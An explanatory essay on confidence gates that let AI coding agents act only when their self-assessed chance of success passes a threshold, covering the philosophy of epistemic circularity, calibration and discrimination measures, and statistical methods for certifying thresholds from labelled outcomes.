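# The Circularity Problem When a Learned System Judges Its Own Competence

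## How a system's confidence decides whether it acts

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read a software repository, edit files and run commands. Suppose an agent has just written a patch for a faulty login service. It can merge the patch into the live code, ask an engineer to look at it, or stop and leave the fault in place. Developers can have the agent, or another copy of the same model, estimate how likely the patch is to work, and let the agent merge it only if the estimate is high enough. Such a rule is a *confidence gate*. It lets a system act only when a score of its own competence passes a threshold, and otherwise makes the system abstain or ask for help.

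Letting a system's confidence decide whether it acts is attractive because people cannot check everything. According to GitHub, the code-hosting company, more than one in five code reviews on its platform now involve an agent, and a single developer can start a dozen agent sessions in a morning. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that developers build around language models, lists low confidence, along with sensitive data and irreversible operations, as a common signal for halting an agent and calling in a person.

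Some products already use such gates. When an agent in a GitHub automation changes an attribute of an issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and requests), it attaches a confidence level to the change. According to GitHub's documentation, a repository setting determines the confidence level required to apply the change without review. The web company Vercel has a similar system, in which an agent sorts patches by risk, approves the low-risk ones itself and leaves the high-risk ones to people. Risk differs from confidence, however, because a patch that is very likely to work can still do great damage if it fails.

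### The gate step by step

The model receives an input, such as a bug report and a repository, and proposes an action, such as a patch. The system also produces a *confidence score*, which is any number offered as its chance of being right or of succeeding. The model may state the score in words ("85%"), or a program may compute it from the probabilities the model assigns to its answer or from how often the model gives the same answer over several tries. A gate then compares the score with a threshold. If the score reaches the threshold, the system acts. Otherwise, it either abstains, which means doing nothing, or escalates, which means handing over to a person or another system.

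In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) write that an agent with no explicit rule for when to ask a human still has an implicit one, because whenever it calls a tool or commits a change, it has chosen not to ask. To measure these implicit thresholds, they gave eight language models prediction tasks, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan, along with a hint and the hint's known accuracy. Each model could then act on its prediction or hand the case to a human. The accuracy at which a model escalated half the time served as its threshold, which was 53% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Replacing one model with the other would therefore greatly change how work is divided between machine and staff, even if no written rule changed.

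*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) also reports a threshold inside the model. The researchers asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 1,000 four-option factual questions and recorded its confidence, then asked the same questions with a fifth option for declining to answer. Confidence in the first round predicted which questions the model would decline in the second far better than question difficulty did, and the model was equally likely to answer or decline at about 77% confidence. To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers took another model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, and added to its internal activity a pattern that marks high or low confidence. This changed the model's confidence without giving it new facts about the questions. Abstention fell from 66.5% under the strongest push towards low confidence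 to 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence.

### The circularity problem

In the simplest version of the gate, a single set of parameters θ, fitted to one body of training data, computes both the action and the score. For an input x, the action is a = f(x; θ) and the score is c = g(x, a; θ), so the score draws on no knowledge that was missing when the action was computed. If the patch is wrong because θ holds nothing about some quirk of the login service, the score is computed without that information too, and may not reveal the error.

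In *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)*, Valiente and Pilly (2024) built an agent for simulated robot-arm tasks. Its actions and its forecast of success both depend on the same internal state, which comes from a world model, a network that compresses what the agent observes and predicts what will happen next. The policy reads this state to choose actions, and another small network reads it to predict whether, and how soon, the agent will complete its task. If the state leaves out an obstacle, neither the action nor the forecast will account for it. The agent also uses the forecast to guide its actions, by adjusting its internal state to raise the predicted chance of success and then acting from the adjusted state. Valiente and Pilly report that this helped on unfamiliar tasks. An important part of the design is that the forecast keeps learning from how the agent's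 attempts turn out.

A language model can likewise misjudge a patch because it looks right. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had models write patches and then had agents built on the same models estimate whether the patches would work. One task, from the OpenLibrary code, required a new identifier to appear in search results. The patch added the identifier to the list of fields that the search fetches. The reviewing agent noticed that the new line matched its neighbours and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. But another function, which shapes the final output, left the field out, so the identifier did not appear. The reviewer thought the fix was complete for the same reason the writer did.

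The word "can" in the statement of the problem matters. When Kaddour and colleagues told an agent to look for bugs in the OpenLibrary patch, it found the omission and gave 25%. It had had access to the relevant code all along. A score can also fall without the model finding the error. For example, a model may have learned that patches to unfamiliar libraries tend to fail, and so give a low number to a patch in which it sees no fault.

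Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, starts from the philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio's worry about how anyone could be sensitive to an error they had failed to detect. Agolli answers that the worry assumes too much unity, because containing information about an error, using it to decide which conclusions to keep, and having access to it in self-assessment are three different things. In language models, one can occur without the others. Researchers can often identify a model's wrong answers better by training a simple classifier on its internal activity than by asking the model. A model may therefore contain information about an error that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

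A gate therefore needs a score that drops when the model has not learned enough. Statisticians call doubt that comes from a lack of knowledge *epistemic uncertainty*. More data could remove it, unlike doubt about the next toss of a fair coin.

### Circular is not the same as inaccurate

Critics of self-assessment tend to conflate two complaints. The first is that a system's judgment of its own competence cannot justify trust in that same judgment. The second is that such judgments are wrong too often to be useful. The first complaint could be entirely correct even if the judgments are accurate.

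*What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013) discusses a driver who reads her fuel gauge for ten days, believes each reading, and concludes that the gauge has never been wrong. She has learned nothing about its reliability, although the gauge in the example is reliable and a mechanic could show this with a dipstick.

A model's confidence scores can be informative even when they come from the same parameters as its answers. In their experiment with GPT-4o, Kumaran and colleagues measured how well the probabilities the model assigned to its answers separated right from wrong. When one right answer and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence about nine times in ten. This figure comes from multiple-choice questions of fact, a much narrower task than writing software patches, and should not be applied to patches. The experimenters could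 establish the scores' accuracy because they had the answer key. Agolli likewise objects to vindicating a method by its own disputed outputs, but not to using a record that compares those outputs with the facts.

An *outcome label* records whether an answer or action was right, and is obtained independently of the model. For a code patch, it might be the result of tests that the agent never saw. Without outcome labels, nobody can tell whether the model's confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong.

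### What it means for a score to be good

Labeled outcomes make it possible to measure a confidence score's calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of success. If a score is well calibrated, about 80% of the cases given 80% confidence succeed. *Discrimination* is how well the score ranks successes above failures. A score can have either property without the other, as shown by an invented example of ten patches, five of which work.

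| Patch | Outcome label | System A | System B | System B, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | works | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| 2 | works | 50% | 98% | 100% |
| 3 | works | 50% | 97% | 100% |
| 4 | works | 50% | 96% | 100% |
| 5 | works | 50% | 95% | 100% |
| 6 | fails | 50% | 90% | 0% |
| 7 | fails | 50% | 88% | 0% |
| 8 | fails | 50% | 85% | 0% |
| 9 | fails | 50% | 82% | 0% |
| 10 | fails | 50% | 80% | 0% |

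System A is perfectly calibrated because it gives every patch a 50% chance of working, and half of them work. But a gate based on that confidence can't separate good patches from bad ones, since a threshold at or below 50% merges all ten and a higher threshold merges none.

System B's numbers are far too high as a group. They average 91%, and the true rate of success is 50%. An engineer who took them at face value and set the threshold at 80% would merge everything, including five broken patches. But every working patch scores above every broken one. Put the threshold at 93%, and the gate makes no mistakes at all on these ten. Equivalently, leave the threshold at 80% and rescale the scores, so that anything above 93% becomes 100% and the rest becomes 0%. (Ten cases are too few for such confidence in a cut-off. In practice one fits a smoother curve to many more cases and tests it on new ones.)

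The usual measure of discrimination is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the share of success-failure pairs in which the success has the higher score, with a tie counting as one half. The table yields 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. System B gives the success the higher score in all 25, so its AUROC is 1. System A ties on all 25, which gives 12.5 out of 25, or 0.5, the level of chance. The "nine times in ten" for GPT-4o was an AUROC of 0.90. For calibration, researchers often report the *expected calibration error*. They sort the cases into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. System A has an error of 0. System B, with its top five patches in one bin and its bottom five in another, has gaps of 3 and 85 percentage points and an error of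 0.44.

Rescaling is an easy way to repair calibration. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) reports on a small language model that was right on about half its questions, with a calibration error of 0.181. A simple correction fitted on half the data reduced the error on the other half to between 0.014 and 0.032. But a correction that preserves the order of the scores cannot change AUROC, which depends only on that order. Kaddour and colleagues found this with GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding model whose estimates for its own patches were much too high. Rescaling cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, but the AUROC stayed at 0.58, with a margin of error that includes chance. Much like System A's, the rescaled estimates were right on average but almost no help in deciding which patch to merge.

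More computation does not necessarily help with ranking either. *SanSi* (2026) describes a model that passes its input through the same layers several times before it decides. With repeated passes, its average confidence rose by 0.100 to 0.869 on answers it got right, and by 0.093 to 0.660 on answers it got wrong. The model became more accurate, but the gap between the two averages stayed near 0.20, and the model was barely better at flagging its own mistakes.

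Good average calibration can also mislead. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments, GPT-5-mini's escalation behaviour implied that it estimated its own accuracy at 80%, close to the true figure of 78%. But across individual conditions, its estimates ranged from 38 points too low on some loan applications to 27 points too high on some toxic-comment tasks. These errors cancelled in the average, which would not have helped a gate used only on toxic comments.

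The source of the outcome labels therefore matters. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a system meets in use and those it was trained or tested on, and it may make both the threshold and the rescaling unreliable. For example, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) put the same school and university questions to seven models in English and in 16 African languages, for which usable training text is scarce. The AUROC of the models' confidence was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. A model could answer 7.6% of the African-language questions, starting with those it was most confident about, without exceeding its own error rate in English. Rescaling the scores separately for each language improved their calibration but did not change that share.

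It is less clear how much of the drop is due to the confidence scores. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that the models did as badly in English as in the African languages, the difference in AUROC almost vanished. The scores also rank answers poorly on hard English questions, so much of the drop in other languages may come from more of the questions being hard.

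## Can a source of judgement vouch for its own reliability?

Because outcome labels are often slow or expensive to collect, a developer might be tempted to have the model mark its own answers and count how many it marks as right. Philosophers have argued for centuries about using a source of judgement to check itself, mostly in connection with human faculties such as sight and memory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* cites Thomas Reid's eighteenth-century view that this is no better than asking a man whether he is honest. The modern debate began with the American philosopher William Alston, who named the problem in the 1980s.

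In *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure*, Bondy calls an argument *epistemically circular* if it concludes that a source of belief is reliable using premises that come from that source and can't be checked against anything else. The source can be a faculty, a witness or an instrument.

### The track-record argument

The obvious way to find out whether something is reliable is to look at how it has done so far. Lynch and Silva (2016), in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, set out Alston's version of this for perception. Take a large and varied set of things that a woman has come to believe by looking and listening, such as that there is a cup on the table or that a bus is passing. She reasons as follows:

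1. My senses indicated each of these things.
2. Each of these things is true.
3. So my senses indicated these things, and they are true.
4. So my senses were accurate about them.
5. So my senses are generally reliable.

Steps 3 to 5 are fine. They combine the two premises, restate the result and generalise from a good sample, much as one might judge a weather forecaster. The problem is how she knows premise 2. She knows that there is a cup on the table, for example, because she looked. Each time she counted a belief as true, she took the reliability of her senses for granted. The argument still isn't circular in the ordinary logical sense, since "my senses are reliable" is not among its premises.

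Alston thought that the argument could still justify its conclusion. He held that a belief is justified if it rests on grounds that are in fact adequate, even if the believer does not know that they are. So if the woman's senses are reliable, she is justified in believing that the cup is there, and can reason from that belief to the conclusion. His view is a form of *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it.

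Rejecting the defence, though it may sound like cheating, would mean that nobody may rely on a source before knowing that it is reliable. Under that rule, the woman could never begin to learn whether her senses are reliable. She would need some true beliefs to test them against, and these would have to come either from her senses, which she may not use yet, or from some other source, whose reliability she would have to establish first. The same regress threatens anyone who appoints one machine to check another. Philosophers call this difficulty the *problem of the criterion*, and the ancient sceptics used it to argue that people should suspend judgement about nearly everything.

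Alston's defence avoids that result, but it doesn't help anyone tell good sources from bad ones. He admitted this, calling what he offered "a stone instead of bread". If crystal balls were reliable, a crystal-ball gazer could show it by the same argument. Lynch and Silva illustrate the problem with two invented characters. Susan believes what her senses indicate. Sally, whenever she seems to see a lake, believes that there is no lake and that she is inside a computer simulation. Each can compile a perfect record for her own method by using that method to check its results, although the two methods contradict each other and at most one is reliable. Alston may well be right about what a person is justified in believing if her source happens to be good, but his argument is useless to someone who needs to know whether a source is good before deciding to use it.

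### Roxanne and her fuel gauge

*Reliabilism Leveled* (2000), a paper by the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, attacks reliabilism with the example of Roxanne, a driver who trusts her fuel gauge for ten days. When the gauge reads "full" on the first day, she believes that the tank is full and infers that the reading is correct. She repeats this each day and concludes that the gauge is reliable. Because the gauge does work, each of her beliefs comes from a reliable process, and reliabilism seems to count them all as justified, including her conclusion about the gauge. Vogel thought it absurd that anyone could learn so much so easily, and called the procedure *bootstrapping*.

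Roxanne is a harder case for Alston than perception was, because a driver can check a gauge with a dipstick, whereas people cannot test their senses without using them. One also cannot say that her argument merely fails to persuade a sceptic, because there is no sceptic in the story, and Roxanne herself doesn't know whether her gauge works.

The flaw is that her procedure would return the same verdict whether or not the gauge worked. If the needle moved at random, she would still read it, believe it and record a match. Probability theory makes the point exact. Let R be the claim that the gauge is reliable, and M the event that Roxanne records ten matches out of ten. Bayes' rule gives the probability of R after M:

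P(R | M) = P(M | R) × P(R) / [P(M | R) × P(R) + P(M | not R) × P(not R)]

Her method guarantees ten matches whether or not the gauge works, so P(M | R) and P(M | not R) are both 1, and the formula reduces to P(R | M) = P(R). If half of all such gauges work, the chance that hers does is still 50% after the ten matches. Suppose instead that she compares the gauge with a dipstick each day, and that a broken gauge would match the dipstick ten times in a row only once in a hundred cases. Ten matches would then raise the chance from 50% to 99%.

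In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum calls Roxanne's project a *no-lose investigation*. At the start of such an investigation, the investigator is not justified in believing the claim. She knows that the investigation will not justify her in believing its opposite, and that if the claim is true, she will end up justified in believing it. Titelbaum holds that no correct theory of justification allows this, apart from odd cases involving memory loss and the like. He illustrates it with a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if he has any, and to make up convincing ones if he hasn't. The jester's stories all happen to be true, but the king learns nothing from them, because he would have heard such stories either way.

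Vogel had doubted this diagnosis because the process that leads a person to believe she is conscious could never lead her to believe she isn't, yet it is perfectly reliable. Titelbaum replies that his first condition excludes this example, since anyone who is conscious has justification for believing it. The reply works because a check that cannot fail is harmless when there is nothing to find out. Roxanne's case is different because she did not already know whether her gas gauge was reliable.

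Bondy points out that real drivers are better placed than Roxanne to check their gauges. They see the needle sink as they drive and jump up when they fill the tank. These checks are crude, but a stuck needle would fail them. To rule out these checks, Bondy has to imagine a family car that Roxanne never drives and only switches on each day to read the gauge.

### Who has to answer for Roxanne?

Vogel aimed his example at reliabilism, but Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, argues that rival theories face the same problem. According to one of them, if a table looks red to someone, she may believe it is red unless she has some reason to distrust her eyes. She needs no earlier evidence that her colour vision works. Cohen imagines testing his own colour vision under this rule. A helper across the room holds up a card. It looks red, so he believes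 it is red, and he notes that his colour vision was correct. After enough cards, he concludes that his colour vision is reliable.

He could have predicted all of those successes before the helper held up the first card. Cohen grants that the test has some value, because if the cards had seemed to change colour as he watched, he would have had a warning. But if red things always looked green to him, the test would not have revealed it. Cohen's extension of the problem succeeds because the absurdity comes from letting a source support beliefs before anyone has reason to think it reliable, and many theories besides reliabilism do that.

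Cohen's own solution is more debatable. He thinks that no step in the card test is faulty, but that the test gives him no new reason to trust his eyes. Before he looks at a card, he can suppose that it looks red, apply the rule that takes him from looks to colours, and conclude that if it looks red, it is red. So he already had whatever reason he has to trust his eyes, and looking at the cards only shows him their colours. The drawback is that people would have some justification, prior to all experience, for believing that their eyes are accurate, even though their eyes could easily have been inaccurate. Cohen admits that this has an air of pulling a rabbit out of a hat. It may be acceptable for sight, since people have to start by trusting something, but it is hard to see why anyone should trust a fuel gauge in the same way.

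Barnett thinks Roxanne made her mistake on the first day, when she believed the tank was full without prior reason to think the gauge reliable. In his view, nobody is justified in trusting a source without such a reason, and consulting a doubtful source about its own reliability is no worse than consulting it about anything else. Requiring prior reason is sensible for instruments, but requiring it for every human faculty at once leads back to the problem of the criterion.

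Briesen argues in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* that reliabilists can reject Roxanne's conclusion as unjustified by their own standard. In Briesen's view, bootstrapping is itself a way of forming beliefs, and it is unreliable because people can apply it to bad gauges as easily as to good ones.

Vogel had anticipated this move and objected that a process's reliability depends on how one describes it. Someone who recognises a maple through her office window is using a very reliable process if it is described as recognising maples by their look, and a very unreliable one if it is described as identifying trees behind a solid obstruction. Roxanne's process likewise looks unreliable when described as "bootstrapping", but might look reliable under a narrower description. Briesen answers that reliabilists need a principled way to choose the description anyway, and that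 any acceptable way will count Roxanne's process as unreliable. Her case therefore creates no new problem for reliabilists, but Briesen's defence is incomplete until they find such a way. He also concedes that reliabilists who condemn bootstrapping may lose their means of showing that their everyday beliefs are justified, even if those beliefs are.

Bondy points out that crystal-ball gazers, readers of tea leaves and people who go with their gut can all produce perfect records by marking their own work. Someone who has only such a record therefore has strong reason to doubt that most sources with similar records are reliable. So the record cannot justify trust in the source, even if each belief that went into it was justified. Hilary Kornblith replies by imagining a person with an unconscious knack for bootstrapping only from good sources. Bondy agrees that her conclusions would be reliable,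 but credits the knack rather than the bootstrapping, just as Wayne Gretzky playing well with a bad hockey stick would not make it a good stick.

Bondy's argument is weakest where it relies on there being many bad sources. If nearly every fuel gauge on the road worked, Roxanne could reasonably believe that hers did. But her reason would then be that broken gauges are rare, and she wouldn't have needed the ten days of readings. Bondy's conclusion still holds because Roxanne's record is equally likely whether or not her gauge works, so by Bayes' rule it is no evidence that the gauge works.

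### Doubting one's own judgement

Self-doubt raises the opposite puzzle. Suppose a doctor has just diagnosed an embolism, a blockage in a blood vessel, when a colleague points out that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. Surely she should become less confident, but the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush shows in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemic Self-Doubt* that it is hard to say how she could do so consistently.

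Suppose the doctor is more than 99% sure of her diagnosis and knows that she is. She can't consistently also give a probability above 5% to the statement "I am more than 99% sure of this diagnosis, and it is wrong." She is certain of the first half of that statement, so the whole is exactly as probable as the diagnosis being wrong. Giving it more than 5% would therefore make her less than 95% sure of the diagnosis, which contradicts the 99% she started with. Just telling her to lower her confidence doesn't help, because she needs a reason to lower it, and that reason is the doubt she can't consistently hold.

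Roush's way out is to distinguish the doctor's confidence from an objective probability, which describes how her confidence relates to the facts. Write P(q) for her confidence in a claim q, and PR for the objective probability. Her *calibration curve* gives, for each level of confidence x, the probability y that q is true when she has that confidence:

PR(q | P(q) = x) = y

The doctor can now be 95% sure of the embolism and also think it likely that, after a night without sleep, her 95% means something lower. These attitudes are in tension, but they don't contradict each other, because they concern different probabilities. To resolve the tension, Roush appeals to a widely accepted principle, that people's confidence should match what they take the objective probability to be. It follows that the doctor should move from x to y:

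P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y

Suppose a person is exhausted and 95% sure of a judgement. If her past cases show that she is right only 70% of the time under those conditions, she should now be 70% sure. Her initial confidence still matters, because the correction at 60% may differ from the correction at 95%. The correction can also raise her confidence if she has a record of being underconfident. Rescaling a model's confidence scores against outcome labels is the same operation.

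Roush's account shows that self-doubt can be rational and explains how to act on it. But the correction is only as good as the calibration curve, which must itself be obtained from some source. Roush describes a doctor who has evidence that he is unreliable. He reviews his old diagnoses, counts each one as correct if he felt confident in it, and concludes that he is reliable after all. A rule that he must discount every diagnosis for his known unreliability would stop him, because he could then never compile such a good record. Roush notes that it is unclear whether the rule would also stop someone who, like Roxanne, starts with no evidence about their reliability.

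Some impairments are also hard for the affected person to notice. A pilot at 10,500 feet calculates that she has enough fuel to reach a more distant airport. Then she remembers the risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs judgement and that people rarely notice when it begins. Redoing the calculation won't settle whether her judgement is impaired, because she would be using the same brain, but measuring her blood oxygen with a finger clip might.

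In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued that the skill a person needs to get something right is often the same skill she needs to notice that she has got it wrong. On their tests of humour, grammar and logic, students in the bottom quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd.

Other psychologists, among them Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller in 2002, objected that statistics alone could produce much of this pattern. If every student, good or bad, guessed that she was at the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter, whose true average is between the 12th and 13th, would overrate themselves by more than 50 points, and the top quarter would underrate themselves by about 22. The weak students would look uniquely blind to their own ability, although none of the students had any insight into theirs. The gap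 in percentiles therefore does little to support Kruger and Dunning's explanation. They had better evidence from another experiment, in which a short training in logic made weak students' ratings of themselves more accurate. Their explanation remains plausible for tasks like grammar, where writing a sentence and checking it require the same knowledge.

### Could the check have come out negative?

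The dispute over Roxanne suggests a practical test that doesn't require deciding whether reliabilism is true. The test is whether a check could have come out negative if the system were unreliable. A dipstick reading and the oxygen reading from the pilot's finger both could have, but Roxanne's log could not.

The answer may depend on the kind of unreliability. The philosopher Alvin Goldman observed that if people's eyesight were wrong at random, they would soon notice many inconsistent beliefs. If it were wrong systematically, they might never notice, as with Cohen's colour vision if red always looked green.

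The same distinction applies to a language model that answers a question ten times and counts agreement among its answers as evidence that they are correct. If the model is guessing, its answers will tend to differ, and it can fail the check. If it has learned something false, or misreads a piece of code the same way on every attempt, it will give the same wrong answer ten times and pass. Agreement is therefore some evidence that the model isn't guessing, but it doesn't help rule out a mistake the model makes every time. How far to trust agreement depends on whether guesses or repeated mistakes are more common among the model's errors, and measuring that requires outcome labels.

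## Setting the threshold from known outcomes

A developer who has outcome labels can use them to set the gate's threshold. How high it should be depends on what success and failure are worth. Suppose that merging a working patch brings a gain b, merging a broken one brings a loss L, and abstaining brings neither. If a patch has probability p of working, the expected value of merging it is

p × b − (1 − p) × L

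Merging is at least as good as abstaining when this is zero or more, which happens when

p ≥ L / (b + L)

C. K. Chow described the optimal rule of this kind in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition. If a working patch earns 1 point and a broken one loses 9, the agent should merge only patches that are at least 90% likely to work. If abstaining also loses 1 point, because an engineer then has to spend time on the patch, the threshold drops to 80%.

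The p in this rule is the true probability of success, but a gate only has the score. Suppose a model gives each patch in a group a 90% chance of working, but only 35% of them work. The gate merges them all, and each merge has an expected value of 0.35 × 1 − 0.65 × 9 = −5.5. The developer would have done better to switch the agent off. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates for its own patches were off by about this much.

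The score doesn't have to be accurate everywhere, though. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold p falls. If the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether a case has an 88% or a 96% chance of success. A developer can therefore use labelled cases to find the score above which patches work often enough, without treating the model's scores as probabilities.

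### Coverage and selective risk

The harm from a failure is often hard to quantify. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving system that hands control back to the driver, where it is unclear how to weigh a needless handover against a mistake. They instead start from an error rate the user will tolerate and look for the gate that lets the system act as often as possible without exceeding that rate. This is *selective prediction*, which means answering only some inputs to make fewer errors on those answered.

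Setting the threshold from known outcomes requires two measurements. *Coverage* is the share of inputs on which the system acts, and *selective risk* is its error rate on that share. In an invented example, ten patches have scores of 98, 96, 95, 91, 90, 84, 80, 71, 60 and 45%, and the ones scored 91, 80, 60 and 45% are broken. The last column uses the gain of 1 and loss of 9 from above.

| Threshold | Patches merged | Broken patches merged | Coverage | Selective risk | Total gain |
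|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3 | 0 | 30% | 0% | +3 |
| 90% | 5 | 1 | 50% | 20% | −5 |
| 84% | 6 | 1 | 60% | 17% | −4 |
| 80% | 7 | 2 | 70% | 29% | −13 |
| 71% | 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% | −12 |
| 45% | 10 | 4 | 100% | 40% | −30 |

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, call this the *risk–coverage trade-off*. A system that acts on everything makes all its usual errors, while one that acts only when it makes no errors may hardly ever act. Risk mostly rises with coverage, but not at every step. For example, lowering the threshold from 90% to 84% lets in one more working patch, which reduces the risk from 20% to 17%.

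Letting a network decline some inputs to reduce its error rate can be worthwhile. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a neural network to sort small photographs into ten categories, and it got about 6.5% of them wrong. They used the network's highest output value as its confidence score. When the network answered only the 96% of photographs with the highest scores, its error rate fell to 4.9%. When it answered only the top 79%, the rate fell to 0.9%.

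### Certifying a threshold

In the table, only three patches passed the 95% threshold, and none were broken. An agent whose patches fail half the time would still produce three good ones in a row one time in eight. To trust a threshold, a developer needs to know how high the true error rate could be, given the errors she has seen.

The simplest case is a run with no errors. Suppose she fixes a threshold in advance, the gate accepts 300 labelled cases, and every one turns out right. If the true error rate among accepted cases is r, the chance of such a run is (1 − r)^300. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives

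r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If the true error rate were above about 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 accepted cases would be less than 5%. So if she sees none, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. A single error would raise that bound to about 1.6%. Only accepted cases count towards the 300, so if the gate accepts three cases in ten, she will have to label about 1,000.

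Usually she doesn't know in advance which threshold to test, and wants to try several. The full procedure is as follows:

1. Run the finished system on a *calibration set*, a sample of cases that played no part in its training, and record a score and an outcome label for each.
2. List the candidate thresholds. For each, count the cases that the gate would accept and the errors among them.
3. From these two counts, compute an upper confidence bound on the error rate among accepted cases, as in the example of the 300.
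4. Make each bound stricter to allow for the number of thresholds on the list.
5. Of the thresholds whose bound is within the target, use the one that accepts the most cases. If there is none, leave the gate shut.

Step 4 is necessary because each threshold has a chance of looking better than it is. With 20 thresholds and a 5% chance of error on each, one of them could easily pass by luck. The standard correction is to divide the 5% by 20, so that each bound has only a 0.25% chance of being wrong. After this correction, 300 cases without an error are enough to certify an error rate of 2% but not 1%, which takes about 600.

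Geifman and El-Yaniv limit the number of thresholds they must allow for by using a binary search, which halves the remaining candidates at each step. With 5,000 labelled photographs, they had to allow for only 13 thresholds. They asked for 99.9% confidence and tried six target error rates from 1% to 6%. On about 5,000 fresh photographs, the error rate stayed below the certified bound for all six targets.

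### Certified thresholds for language models

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) applies the same procedure to language models that answer questions. Dong and Shinnou tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, all small and old by late-2026 standards. To compute a score called *semantic entropy*, they had the model answer each question ten times, used a program to group the answers by meaning, and measured how widely the answers spread across the groups. They then split the questions at random into calibration and test halves 100 times.

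These are some of their results on a multiple-choice test of common sense:

| Model | Error rate with no gate | Target | Error rate on answers given | Share answered | Splits with no usable threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 10% | 9.2% | 86.5% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 5% | 4.4% | 66.1% | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 10% | 9.0% | 60.8% | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 5% | 4.1% | 39.1% | 0 |
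| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 10% | 7.1% | 13.2% | 0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 5% | 5.5% | 4.1% | 86 |

The choice of bound can determine whether a usable threshold is found. The table uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which computes the exact probabilities, as in the example of the 300. Dong and Shinnou also tried Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler and adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the observed error rate, where n is the number of accepted cases and δ is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong. For 300 flawless cases at 95% confidence, that margin alone is 7%. On a set of trivia questions with a 5% target, Hoeffding's bound gave no usable threshold in any of the 100 splits for six of the seven models, while the exact bound gave one in every split for four of the seven.

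The error rate in the last row of the table is above the target. The procedure certified no threshold for Vicuna-13B in 86 splits, and in the 14 where it certified one, the error rate averaged 5.5%. Dong and Shinnou prove only that the procedure will rarely certify a bad threshold, and a split with no threshold counts as a success. When a target is barely achievable, the few thresholds that pass may have passed because of a lucky calibration sample. A developer who keeps drawing new samples until a threshold passes would have no guarantee.

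A smaller gap between the proof and the experiments is that the proof divides δ by the number of thresholds and the experiments don't. A known shortcut makes the division unnecessary, but only if testing starts at the strictest threshold and stops at the first failure. Dong and Shinnou appeal to this shortcut, but their printed algorithm continues after a failure and keeps the loosest threshold that passes. The proof therefore doesn't strictly cover their figures, although nearly all of them are below target.

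### Errors among all cases and errors among accepted cases

Many papers on abstention offer a guarantee that sounds the same but is much weaker. They use *conformal prediction*, a family of methods that derive a guarantee from a calibration set without assuming anything about how the data are distributed. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) uses it to limit a language model's rate of false answers, and *Pause and Reflect* (2026) uses it to limit the errors of a model that votes among several chains of reasoning.

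In *Pause and Reflect*, a case counts as an error only if the system answers and the answer is wrong. Abstentions count as harmless. The method used there, conformal risk control, takes the loosest threshold for which

(errors in the calibration set + 1) / (calibration cases + 1) ≤ target

The added 1 in the numerator counts the next case as an error. With 999 calibration cases and a target of 5%, the gate may let through at most 49 errors.

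This limits errors as a share of all cases, including those on which the system abstained. That share equals coverage times selective risk, so a system can keep it low by rarely acting. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 bugs, merges patches for 100, and gets 40 wrong. Its overall error rate is 4%, within a 5% target, yet 40% of its merged patches are broken. The overall rate may suit an operator who wants to limit the total number of bad merges, but an engineer whose work depends on a merged patch needs the selective risk.

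Conformal risk control doesn't directly extend to selective risk because its proof requires that loosening the threshold never reduces the error measure. The overall error rate meets this condition, but selective risk doesn't. In the example of the ten patches, loosening the threshold lowered selective risk from 20% to 17%. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) reviews ways around the problem, including the upper confidence bound and a method called LEC, which rewrites the target as a sum. For a target of 5%, every wrong answer that the gate accepts adds 0.95, every right one subtracts 0.05, and the expected total must not exceed zero. It therefore takes 19 accepted right answers to offset each wrong one.

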